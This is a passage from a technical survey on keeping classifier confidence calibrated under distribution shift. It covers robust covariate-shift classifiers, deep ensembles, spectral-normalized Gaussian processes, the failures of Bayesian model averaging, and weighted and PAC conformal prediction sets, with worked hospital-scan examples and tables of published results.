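The loss is linear in g and convex in f, so swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value of the game. For a fixed g, the best forecast is g itself, and its loss is the entropy of g. The solution is therefore the distribution with the highest average entropy on the target among those that match the source statistics.

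To find it, let θ be the Lagrange multipliers for the statistics, and λ(x) the one that makes the probabilities at x sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y | x) to zero gives

−q(x)[log f(y | x) + 1] + p(x) θ·s(x, y) + λ(x) = 0.

The entropy term contains q because the loss is on the target, and the statistics term contains p because the labels come from the source. Dividing by q(x) gives

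f(y | x) ∝ exp[(p(x)/q(x)) θ·s(x, y)].

This is logistic regression with the logits multiplied by p(x)/q(x), the inverse of the importance weight, so w(x) acts as a separate temperature for each input. With two labels and a gap of 3 between their logits, the confidence is 0.95 where the ratio is 1, 0.57 where it is 0.1, and 0.5 where the source has no inputs. The method therefore doesn't need the source and target to overlap.

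Fitting θ does not require target labels either. The gradient of log f(y | x) contains the factor p(x)/q(x), and averaging over the target multiplies it by q(x). The two q(x) terms cancel, which leaves

gradient = c − E_p[Σ_y f(y | x) s(x, y)],

an ordinary average over the source. No example receives a large weight, so the variance that limits importance weighting does not arise in this step. Liu and Ziebart also show that importance weighting is a special case of their game. It results from assuming that the reweighted source statistics hold exactly in the target, which is a much stronger assumption than matching them in the source.

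### How the choice of statistics affects caution

In the A/B example, let the label be whether the original model's prediction is right, and let the only statistic be its source accuracy of 0.90. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is 4 for type A and 0.25 for type B. Matching the statistic requires

0.8σ(4θ) + 0.2σ(θ/4) = 0.90,

which gives θ ≈ 1.03 and confidences of 0.98 for A and 0.56 for B. The true accuracies are 0.95 and 0.70. The robust classifier is therefore slightly overconfident on A and 14 points underconfident on B. At the second hospital its ECE is 11.6%, compared with 15% for the original model. Its squared error is 0.385, an improvement on the original 0.42 but slightly worse than the 0.375 that the right single temperature would achieve.

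If developers instead match the accuracy on A and the accuracy on B separately, the statistics determine both values, and the classifier gives 0.95 to A and 0.70 to B. Liu and Ziebart therefore advise choosing statistics that stop the classifier from being certain only where target inputs are rare. If the source contains no B scans, no statistic can help, and the classifier gives 0.95 to A and 0.5 to B. Its average confidence at the second hospital is 0.59, which was also the accuracy estimate with the smallest worst-case error.

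Liu and Ziebart tested the robust classifier on four public datasets, about mushrooms, cars, tic-tac-toe positions and nursery-school applications. They drew 50 biased source samples from each and measured the log loss on unbiased target samples. The robust classifier averaged less than 1 bit on all four. Logistic regression, with or without importance weights, averaged significantly more than 1 bit on the first three, even with heavy regularisation, so a constant forecast of 50% would have done better. On the nursery data, logistic regression had a lower loss than the robust classifier, both with and without weights, because the patterns it extrapolated also held in the target.

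### The robust classifier in deep networks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TransCal, adapted the method to images in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*. Their system has one network that computes features and logits as usual and another that serves as a domain discriminator. The system multiplies the logits by the discriminator's odds that an image comes from the source. With equal numbers of source and target images in training, these odds estimate p(x)/q(x).

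The two networks train together, so the discriminator learns from the label loss as well as from its own task. Another term discourages extreme probabilities during training. At test time, this term only divides all logits by 1 + r, where r is a setting between 0 and 1, so it adds an ordinary temperature between 1 and 2.

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the ImageNet categories, Wang, Liu and colleagues grouped images by how often human annotators had matched them to their label. In the group that people found hardest, the ECE was 26.9% with ordinary training, 26.2% with temperature scaling and 1.3% with the robust method. In the easiest group, it fell from 3.2% to 0.2%. With the robust method, three of the five groups had an ECE of 0.2% or less, which is surprisingly low because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would usually score higher by chance, even if a group held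 all 10,000 images of an ImageNetV2 test set. On Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA, the robust method tended to be underconfident, as the theory predicts.

### What errors in the density ratio do

In weighted temperature scaling, one badly overestimated weight can change the temperature for every input, whereas in the robust classifier, once training is over, an error in the ratio at one input changes the confidence only at that input. If the scaled gap between two logits is u, the confidence changes by uσ(u)[1 − σ(u)] per unit change in the logarithm of the ratio. This rate never exceeds 0.224, so a 10% error in the ratio changes the confidence by at most about 2 percentage points. Larger errors can have a substantial effect. With an original gap of 3, estimating the ratio as 0.5 when it is really 0.1 raises the confidence from 0.57 to 0.82.

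Having many features makes importance weighting imprecise, and it can also make the robust classifier far too cautious, even when the density ratios are exact. In the earlier Gaussian example, where every feature shifts by half a standard deviation, the median of p(x)/q(x) over target inputs is 0.08 with 20 features and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ with 100. With 100 features, the robust classifier would give almost uniform forecasts for nearly all target inputs, even if only one feature affected the label.

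Researchers therefore limit the ratio. Liu and Ziebart bound it, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) regularises the logistic regression that estimates it. Wang, Liu and colleagues learned ratios that mostly lie between 0.1 and 10, because the label loss also affects the discriminator. They warn that these are no longer true density ratios.

Such limits prevent extreme caution but weaken the protection far from the data. A ratio that never falls below 0.1 is equivalent to a temperature of at most 10. In the earlier ReLU example, where the logit gap was 0.5t, the confidence would still reach 0.993 at t = 100. Dong and colleagues list the deep version among the methods that cannot handle unbounded density ratios. This limitation seems to come more from the learned ratio than from the formula, in which an unbounded weight gives a uniform forecast.

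### Averaging networks that disagree

Other methods lower confidence without any target inputs, so they can be used from the first patient at a new hospital. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Its confidence, the highest of these averaged probabilities, is never greater than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever the members give their highest probability to different labels. Suppose there are two labels and each of five networks gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's confidence is 0.99 if all five favor the same label, but about 0.79 if one favors the other.

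An ensemble's members usually agree near the training data, where the labels constrain them all. They have more room to differ elsewhere, but they aren't guaranteed to. As an input moves away from the origin along a ray, each ReLU network's confidence approaches 1, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that predict the most common label. If all the members extrapolate the same way, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

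*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested networks on images, text and online advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. Under weak distortions, the methods had similarly low ECE. Under strong distortions, ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy, while the ECE of temperature scaling rose considerably. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary networks under medium and strong distortions, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although adding more networks, up to 50, still helped somewhat.

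Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed the same protocol on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, using the strongest distortions:

| Method | Accuracy, original images | ECE, original images | Accuracy, distorted images | ECE, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 55.8% | 32.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 57.8% | 25.1% |
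| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 57.5% | 20.6% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 54.7% | 30.8% |

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and averages several predictions from one network. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing one set of weights among its members, each of which rescales them slightly. Its members were nearly identical, so averaging them had little effect, although the paper that introduced BatchEnsemble had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. The full ensemble removed about a third of the single network's calibration error on distorted images. If the remaining error is all overconfidence, the full ensemble's average confidence was still about 78%, while 57.5% of its predictions were right.

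Artificial distortions may not represent the shifts that developers encounter. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including chest X-rays from other hospitals and mammograms from other scanners. Ensembles of three were better calibrated than their members under shift, whatever the recalibration method. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked better under shift than fitting one to the finished ensemble, but often worse on source data. The inequality above would suggest this pattern, since averaging calibrated members lowers their confidence further. That improves calibration if the shift has made them overconfident and worsens it if it hasn't.

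### Output layers that respond to distance

A single network can also lower its confidence with distance if its last layer returns a range of plausible logits. Suppose that the gap between two logits is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. Averaging the probability over this distribution gives approximately

confidence = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

For m = 3, this is 0.95 when v = 0, 0.79 when v = 10 and 0.62 when v = 100.

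The effect far from the data depends on how m and v change with distance. If the layer places a Gaussian distribution over its weights and receives ReLU features, m and √v both eventually grow in proportion to distance, so the confidence levels off. With m = √v = 0.5t, it approaches 0.83 instead of 1. A Gaussian process can instead use a bell-shaped function to measure how similar each input is to the training examples. Far from all of them, m returns to zero and v rises to its maximum, so the confidence returns to 0.5.

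These comparisons use the network's features, so they fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs. In a layer of the form h(x) = x + g(x), suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor L < 1. Then

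(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖,

so distinct inputs remain distinct. As with invertible feature maps, the drawback is that the layer also preserves scanner noise, which can then lower the confidence for no good reason.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP is about as well calibrated as a deep ensemble and takes roughly as much computation as running one network. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that SNGP spread its probabilities more widely than an ordinary network on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved overconfidence on satellite images under heavy cloud.

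A more direct test requires knowing how uncertain a model should be. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from known families of random functions, so they could compute the right uncertainty at each point. For each of 17 methods, they then ranked the points by the method's estimate of the uncertainty that more data could remove. The rankings from SNGP and another Gaussian-process method agreed best with the true ranking. Spectral normalisation improved methods that rely on one network's features, but made no difference to ensembles.

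One of their experiments shows what distance can miss. They trained models on white wines and asked whether the estimated uncertainty would separate red wines from new white ones. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | All wines | Wines matched by distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained to separate red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

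When the red and white wines were equally far from the training data, SNGP's uncertainty barely distinguished them, even though their combinations of properties still differed clearly. The ensemble did somewhat better because its members disagreed more about the red wines. All these tests involved predicting numbers and ranking uncertainty, so they do not show which method would give a classifier the best-calibrated probabilities.

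### Why Bayesian averaging can fail

Bayesian neural networks seem to offer the most principled version of this approach. Developers start with a prior distribution over the network's weights, update it with the training data, and average the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Where the data do not determine the prediction, different settings should give different predictions, and the average should be uncertain.

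In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) computed a Bayesian model average using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. But on heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network.

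Their explanation starts with pixels that are always black in the training data, as in the corners of MNIST digits. The first layer multiplies each such pixel by a weight, but the product is always zero, so the weight has no effect on the training predictions. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight v is proportional to

(likelihood without v) × (prior for the other weights) × (prior for v).

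The posterior for v is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights sets v to zero, whereas Bayesian model averaging averages predictions over values of v drawn at random from the prior.

When a test image has noise in its corners, the conventional network ignores it, while each sampled network adds a random number to every unit in its first hidden layer. These numbers have mean zero, but averaging the predictions does not cancel their effect because the network is nonlinear. If a ReLU unit should receive 0 and instead receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The noise therefore changes the average prediction as well as the spread of the predictions. In models that are linear in their weights, including Gaussian-process regression, the average prediction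 equals the prediction from the single most probable setting of the weights, so this failure usually does not occur.

Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, as when several pixels always add up to the same value. For convolutional networks, the result applies to directions in which small image patches do not vary. Consistent with this, noise, which breaks such regularities, did much more damage than rotating or shifting the image, which mostly preserves them.

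Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because every member is a conventionally trained network. This protection depends on the weight penalty, since without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values. For Bayesian networks, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. This prior made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles on several shifts, but it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

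Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. However, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) calls it an open question whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps.

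### When caution costs too much

The main objection to all these methods is that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily difficult. If a model generalises well to a new hospital, lowering its confidence discards useful information. This loss may not show up in the ECE alone, as with the model that gave every patient the base rate. With two equally common labels, a uniform forecast has an ECE of zero but a squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for a calibrated model that is right 90% of the time.

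The squared error also gives a simple rule for when full caution pays. Suppose that a model with two labels has confidence c on some group of inputs and is right on a share a of them. Its squared error there is 2[a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²]. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving gives

a = (c + 0.5)/2.

Replacing the forecasts with 0.5 lowers the squared error only if the accuracy is below the midpoint between the confidence and 0.5. For a confidence of 0.9, this threshold is 70%. A model that is right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 points, but its forecasts are still better than uniform ones. Lowering its confidence to 0.75 would be better than either. Unlabelled inputs can show that a group is far from the source, but not whether its accuracy is above or below the threshold.

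In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were already underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the shifted test set ImageNetV2, their expected calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The shift reduced the newer models' accuracy relative to their confidence, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts, so lowering its confidence further would have made its calibration worse. These results may not apply to medical models, since the patterns found on ImageNet transferred poorly to four biomedical datasets.

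Combining several methods can also lower confidence too much. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of their tasks, to the data used to fit the temperature. This improved single models' calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but sometimes made it substantially worse on source data. Adjusting the temperature by each image's distance from the training data had mixed effects, with large gains on mammograms and little change on several other tasks. For ensembles, whose averaging already lowers confidence, adding the texture images often made calibration worse on both source and shifted data.

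## The case for prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Instead of giving each label a probability, a model can return a prediction set. This is a list of the labels that remain plausible for an input, and developers choose in advance how often it should contain the true one. For a numerical outcome, the set is usually an interval. The share of cases in which the set contains the truth is its coverage. With a permitted error rate α, the goal is

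P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, provides the coverage guarantee for any model. A bad model makes the sets larger but does not reduce their coverage.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Train a model on part of the labelled data and keep n other examples for calibration.
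2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as one minus the model's probability for y.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label.
4. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. For a patient whose three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

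The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration examples, k is larger than n, and the set must contain every label.

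A new hospital breaks exchangeability. Suppose there are two labels and the model predicts with 0.90 confidence on all 1,000 scans in the A/B example. The true label's score is 0.1 for the 900 scans the model gets right and 0.9 for the 100 it gets wrong. For 85% coverage, the threshold is the 851st smallest score, 0.1, so every set contains only the predicted label. These sets cover 90% of patients at the first hospital but only 75% at the second.

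### Weighting the scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee with importance weights. Under covariate shift, the new example's density differs from that of the n calibration examples only by an extra factor w(x). If we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which is new, the probability that example i is the new one is therefore w(x_i) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. Without shift, it would be 1/(n + 1).

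The threshold for a new input x becomes the smallest t for which

Σ w(x_i) over calibration examples with s_i ≤ t, divided by [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)], is at least 1 − α.

The weights are normalized by a sum that includes the new input's own weight. The new input's score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinitely high. If overlap holds and the weights are exact, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration examples. The weights need to be known only up to a constant factor, which cancels when they are normalized.

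In the A/B example, correct predictions carry only 75% of the weight, so the threshold for 85% coverage rises to 0.9 and every set contains both labels. The guarantee now holds at the second hospital, but the sets are uninformative because the score cannot separate A scans from B scans.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, with five inputs. They created the shift by resampling the test data with known weights and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from a domain discriminator. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. The weights were easy to estimate here because there were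 few inputs and one of the two discriminators had the right mathematical form.

### When the set contains everything

Let S be the sum of the calibration weights. Even if the threshold admits every calibration score, their share of the total is only S/(S + w(x)). A finite threshold therefore exists only if

w(x) ≤ αS/(1 − α).

With S = 100 and α = 0.1, any input with a weight above 11.1 gets a set that contains every label or, in regression, an infinitely wide interval. Weighted temperature scaling would return an ordinary confidence for the same input, with nothing to show that its weight is so large.

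If only 0.1% of the first hospital's scans are type B, the weight of B is 800. When a sample of 1,000 scans contains one B scan, the weights sum to about 1,000 and the limit is 111. When it contains none, they sum to about 200 and the limit is 22. The weight of B exceeds the limit in both cases, so every B scan at the second hospital gets both labels. Type A scans keep a finite threshold, but in the sample with one B scan, that scan carries 80% of the weight and its score alone determines the threshold.

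The warning depends on an accurate estimate of the new input's weight. Tibshirani and colleagues clipped the probabilities from one discriminator to between 0.01 and 0.99, because in about 2% of cases it returned exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight. When the source and target pools are the same size, clipping caps the weight at 99. If 1,000 calibration weights average 1, no input can then exceed the warning threshold of 111, however far it lies from the source.

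The same effect appears in anomaly detection. In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) study weighted conformal p-values, which measure how unusual an item's score is compared with the calibration scores. An item's p-value cannot fall below w(x)/(S + w(x)), so even the most extreme anomaly may go undetected if its weight is large. The standard remedy adds a random number, but the p-value of such an anomaly is then uniformly distributed between zero and the old minimum. Smoothing the scores removes both problems, but the resulting guarantee holds only in large samples.

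### Coverage for the calibration sample in hand

The guarantee so far is an average over new patients and all possible calibration samples. A hospital has only one sample, and its sets may cover fewer patients than promised. Without a shift, coverage varies across calibration samples with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n), where n is the number of calibration examples. This is 0.95 percentage points for α = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Unequal weights usually increase the variation. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that coverage is below the target for about half of all large calibration samples.

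A stricter guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), requires the error rate on new inputs to be at most α for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. Park, Dobriban and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, construct prediction sets with this guarantee by rejection sampling. If no weight exceeds b, they keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/b. The kept examples have a density proportional to p(x)w(x) = q(x), so they are a labelled sample from the target distribution.

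In the A/B example b = 4, so the method keeps each A scan with probability 1/16 and every B scan. On average this leaves 50 A scans and 200 B scans, the mix at the second hospital. Developers then choose the smallest sets for which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, an exact binomial bound, is at most α. With 250 scans, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets may miss the true label on at most 16 scans, or 6.4%. This limit is below 10% because the guarantee must hold with at least 95% confidence.

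The method keeps only about one labelled example in b, where b is the largest importance weight. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs to keep at least 29 examples, even if the prediction sets contain the true label every time. If 1% of the first hospital's scans are B scans, the largest weight is 80, so the method keeps about 12 of 1,000 labelled examples. Because this is fewer than 29, every prediction set must contain all possible labels.

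When the weights are uncertain, Park, Dobriban and colleagues use an interval for each one. They take the upper end for examples whose true label the set misses and the lower end for the others, which gives the highest error rate consistent with the intervals. In tests on nine shifts built from two image collections, DomainNet and ImageNet, this version met the error bound on all nine, while unweighted PAC sets and Tibshirani's weighted sets did not meet it on all nine. Tibshirani's method guarantees only average coverage, so this result does not contradict its guarantee. In some of these shifts, such as artificially corrupted photographs, the target contains inputs that the source lacks. The researchers first trained the network to align source and target features, and weights based on such features may lose information, as described earlier.

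### When only a few inputs have large weights

A single rare group can make b large. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the two are otherwise similar. The weight is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that depend on the largest weight are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, even though the change affects only about 1% of the target and the permitted error rate is 5%.

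Pournaderi's proof replaces the largest weight with an average. Let β be the level at which developers take the weighted threshold, and suppose that the resulting coverage is below β − γ. The threshold must then lie below a fixed number t*, the score that a share β − γ of target examples do not exceed. This can happen only if

Σ_i w(x_i) [1{s_i < t*} − β] ≥ 0,

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The terms are independent and bounded, and their average is at most −γ, so one standard inequality limits the probability that their sum reaches zero. That probability depends on the variance of the terms, which in turn depends mainly on the weights of the target inputs whose sets miss the truth. These inputs make up a share of about α. In the worst case, they are the inputs with the largest weights.

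The relevant quantity is therefore the average weight over the 5% of the target where the weights are largest. In the example, this is

(1.05% × 20.99 + 3.95% × 0.99) / 5% = 5.2,

so the calibration set behaves as if it were about 5 times smaller, not 21. To obtain a PAC guarantee, developers run the weighted method at a higher target. With δ = 0.05, the target rises from 95% to 97.8% with 2,000 calibration examples and to 95.9% with 20,000.

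Pournaderi compared methods on simulated data of this kind, with a slightly tighter inequality. The table shows how much wider the median interval was than one without any PAC guarantee:

| Calibration examples | Rejection sampling | Weighted threshold | Rejection sampling, clipped weights | Weighted threshold, clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36.8% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 18.4% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
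| 20,000 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Clipping helps with small samples because ignoring the subgroup's extra weight lowers coverage by only about one point, which the method adds to the target. The advantage over rejection sampling disappears when large weights are common. In another simulation, the largest weight was 4.07 and the top 5% averaged 3.97. Because its binomial bound is exact, rejection sampling gave intervals only 9.6% wider than the baseline, compared with 13.1% for the weighted threshold.

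Some coverage error is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that sets one threshold, there are score distributions on which the coverage misses its target by an amount of order √(E_p[w²]α(1 − α)/n) with probability at least 1/4. A larger mean squared weight therefore makes coverage less precise, as it does for weighted estimates of accuracy.

### Estimated and unbounded weights

These PAC guarantees assume known weights or reliable intervals for them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) makes the same criticism of weighted conformal prediction in general, stressing that covariate shift must hold and that developers must know a high-dimensional density ratio or approximate it well. If the estimated weights average 1 over the source, coverage drops by at most half the weights' average absolute error.

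The actual loss can be much smaller, because only errors related to the score matter. In one of Pournaderi's simulations with five inputs, weights from kernel density estimates were so inaccurate that this bound allowed a loss of 19 points, but the actual loss was 0.3 points. The weights were still useless for a PAC guarantee, because the largest estimate was 36, when the true maximum was about 4, and this raised the required target by 20 points when only 10 were available.

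Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, handle weights that are both unknown and unbounded. They fit the weights by least squares among functions already clipped at a limit B, which is more stable than clipping a finished estimate. Clipping removes an average weight of

Δ = E_p[max(w − B, 0)] = 1 − E_p[min(w, B)],

and coverage falls by at most this amount. Developers can estimate Δ as one minus the average clipped weight on unlabelled source inputs, then raise the target by Δ plus a margin for estimation error.

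For source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a weight of 1/(2√x), the mean squared weight is infinite, but Δ is only 1/(4B). With B = 10, Δ is 0.025, so raising the target from 90% to 92.5% offsets the clipping. Wang and Goel also prove an upper limit on coverage for the given calibration sample, so the method cannot succeed just by returning huge sets. The number of labels it needs grows with B² but does not depend on the mean squared weight.

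This correction works only if little of the target distribution lies where the weights are large. With 1% B scans at the first hospital, clipping the weight of 80 at 40 gives Δ = 0.01 × (80 − 40) = 0.40. The coverage target would have to rise from 90% to 130%, so every set would contain all the labels. The correction also assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true weights or comes close to them. If it doesn't, coverage can fall short, and Wang and Goel say developers cannot estimate by how much.

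They tested the method on wildlife-camera photographs of 182 animal species, using 20 locations for the source and 20 new ones for the target. Over 30 trials with a target coverage of 80%, unweighted sets covered substantially too few photographs. Ordinary weighted sets and clipped ones both averaged close to 80%, and coverage varied least between trials for the clipped sets. But setting the clipping limit B to 40 or 80 led to significant under-coverage, and cross-validation is unreliable for choosing B because large weights make its results unstable.

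### Covering only part of the target

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, estimate the weights by kernel mean matching, with a cap of 30 on each weight. They bound the coverage error by the remaining mismatch between the weighted source and the target, an approximation error, and

(5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size).

With δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 1,000, the last term alone is 20 points, so the bound mainly shows that good weights should give a close match without letting a few examples dominate.

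Their selective version jointly chooses the source weights and a number between 0 and 1 for each target input, subject to keeping at least a set share of the target. It then discards the target inputs with low numbers and computes new weights for the rest.

The tests used five collections of molecules, with labels such as toxicity. The 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each collection served as the target, and the selective version kept half of them. The table gives the average gap between actual and intended coverage, in percentage points, over intended levels from 50% to 90%:

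| Dataset | No weights | Discriminator weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Kernel mean matching improved on unweighted sets in all five collections, while discriminator weights made the sets worse on HIV. The selective version had the smallest coverage gaps, but its guarantee applies only to the molecules it keeps, which are the ones most like the source data. A fairer comparison would score every method on the same half of the molecules. On BBB-Martins the gap was still 21 points after selection. This may be because the 64 network features used to compute the weights lost information about the labels, or because the shift is not a covariate shift.

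### What a set leaves out

A coverage of 90% is an average over patients, so a particular set can be more or less than 90% likely to be right. Suppose half the patients get a set with every diagnosis, which is always right, and the other half get a single diagnosis, which is right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but a doctor who treats each single diagnosis as 90% certain is overconfident by 10 points. Coverage can also be uninformative, as the ECE can. A method that ignores the scan and returns every label for a random 90% of patients and an empty set for the rest has exactly 90% coverage under any shift.

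Coverage can also differ between kinds of input. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, warn that sets with the right overall coverage can systematically miss the truth in some regions. In the A/B example, sets containing only the predicted label cover 95% of A scans and 70% of B scans. Meeting a 75% coverage target at the second hospital would hide the poor coverage of B scans.

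Coverage of 90% at every input would solve this problem and make importance weights unnecessary, because it would hold under any change in the mix of inputs. But no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still produce useful sets. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical outcomes, a method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length at any input value that has probability zero, as every value of a continuous measurement does. The two-worlds argument applies here because the calibration data almost surely contain no example with exactly that value.

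Developers can guarantee coverage for each of a few known groups by calibrating each group separately. For example, if they can tell type A scans from type B scans, they can calibrate each type for 85% coverage. A scans then get only the predicted label, and B scans get both labels. If the shift changes only the mix of the two types, this guarantee holds without weights at any hospital. But each group needs its own calibration examples, and someone has to know in advance which groups matter.

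Localised methods replace fixed groups with a neighbourhood, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. Min and colleagues split the error in coverage into three parts, due to estimating the score, having few calibration examples, and the difference between the weighted examples and the new input. A smaller neighbourhood reduces that difference but leaves fewer examples to set the threshold. They also develop localised methods for covariate shift, whose coverage approaches the target at each input as the samples grow. For a finite sample, the error depends on how smoothly the scores change across inputs, whereas the coverage guarantee requires no smoothness assumption.

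## The case for calibrating without importance weights

Importance weighting is meant to reproduce the target's full input distribution, but calibration doesn't require this. By the expectation consistency theorem, a calibrated model stays calibrated as long as its average accuracy at each confidence level stays the same.

Fitting a single temperature needs even less. At temperature T, the log loss of an example with logits z and true label y is log Σ_k exp(z_k/T) − z_y/T, so its average over the target is

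E_q[log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)] − E_q[z_y]/T.

Developers can compute the first average from unlabelled inputs. The labels enter only through E_q[z_y], the average logit of the true label, which is a single number. In the A/B example, the predicted label has a logit of log 9 (2.20) and the other label has a logit of 0, so E_q[z_y] is 2.20 times the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.75 gives 1.65, and the loss is then smallest at T = 2. Developers could therefore choose T using a good estimate of the accuracy at the second hospital.

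Weighted source labels provide such an estimate, but it is often unstable. Several newer methods avoid weights by making an assumption about where the model makes errors.

### Estimating the target accuracy directly

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Coby Penso, argues that accuracy estimated from weighted source labels is also too high. Networks adapted to a target by aligning features were still more accurate on source images than on target images. For the Office-Home shift from art to clip art, Penso used a discriminator to sort the source images into five groups by how much they resembled the target. Accuracy was about the same in all five groups and higher than on the target. No reweighting of such groups can bring the average down to the target accuracy, so the fitted temperature is too small. Over nine Office-Home pairs, the best temperature averaged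 2.86, but TransCal chose 1.57 on average and Park and colleagues' method 1.46.

This is evidence against the weights these methods estimate, not against the weighting identity. Either one of the identity's conditions (overlap, covariate shift and exact weights) failed, or the discriminator's features lost the information that separates easy images from hard ones.

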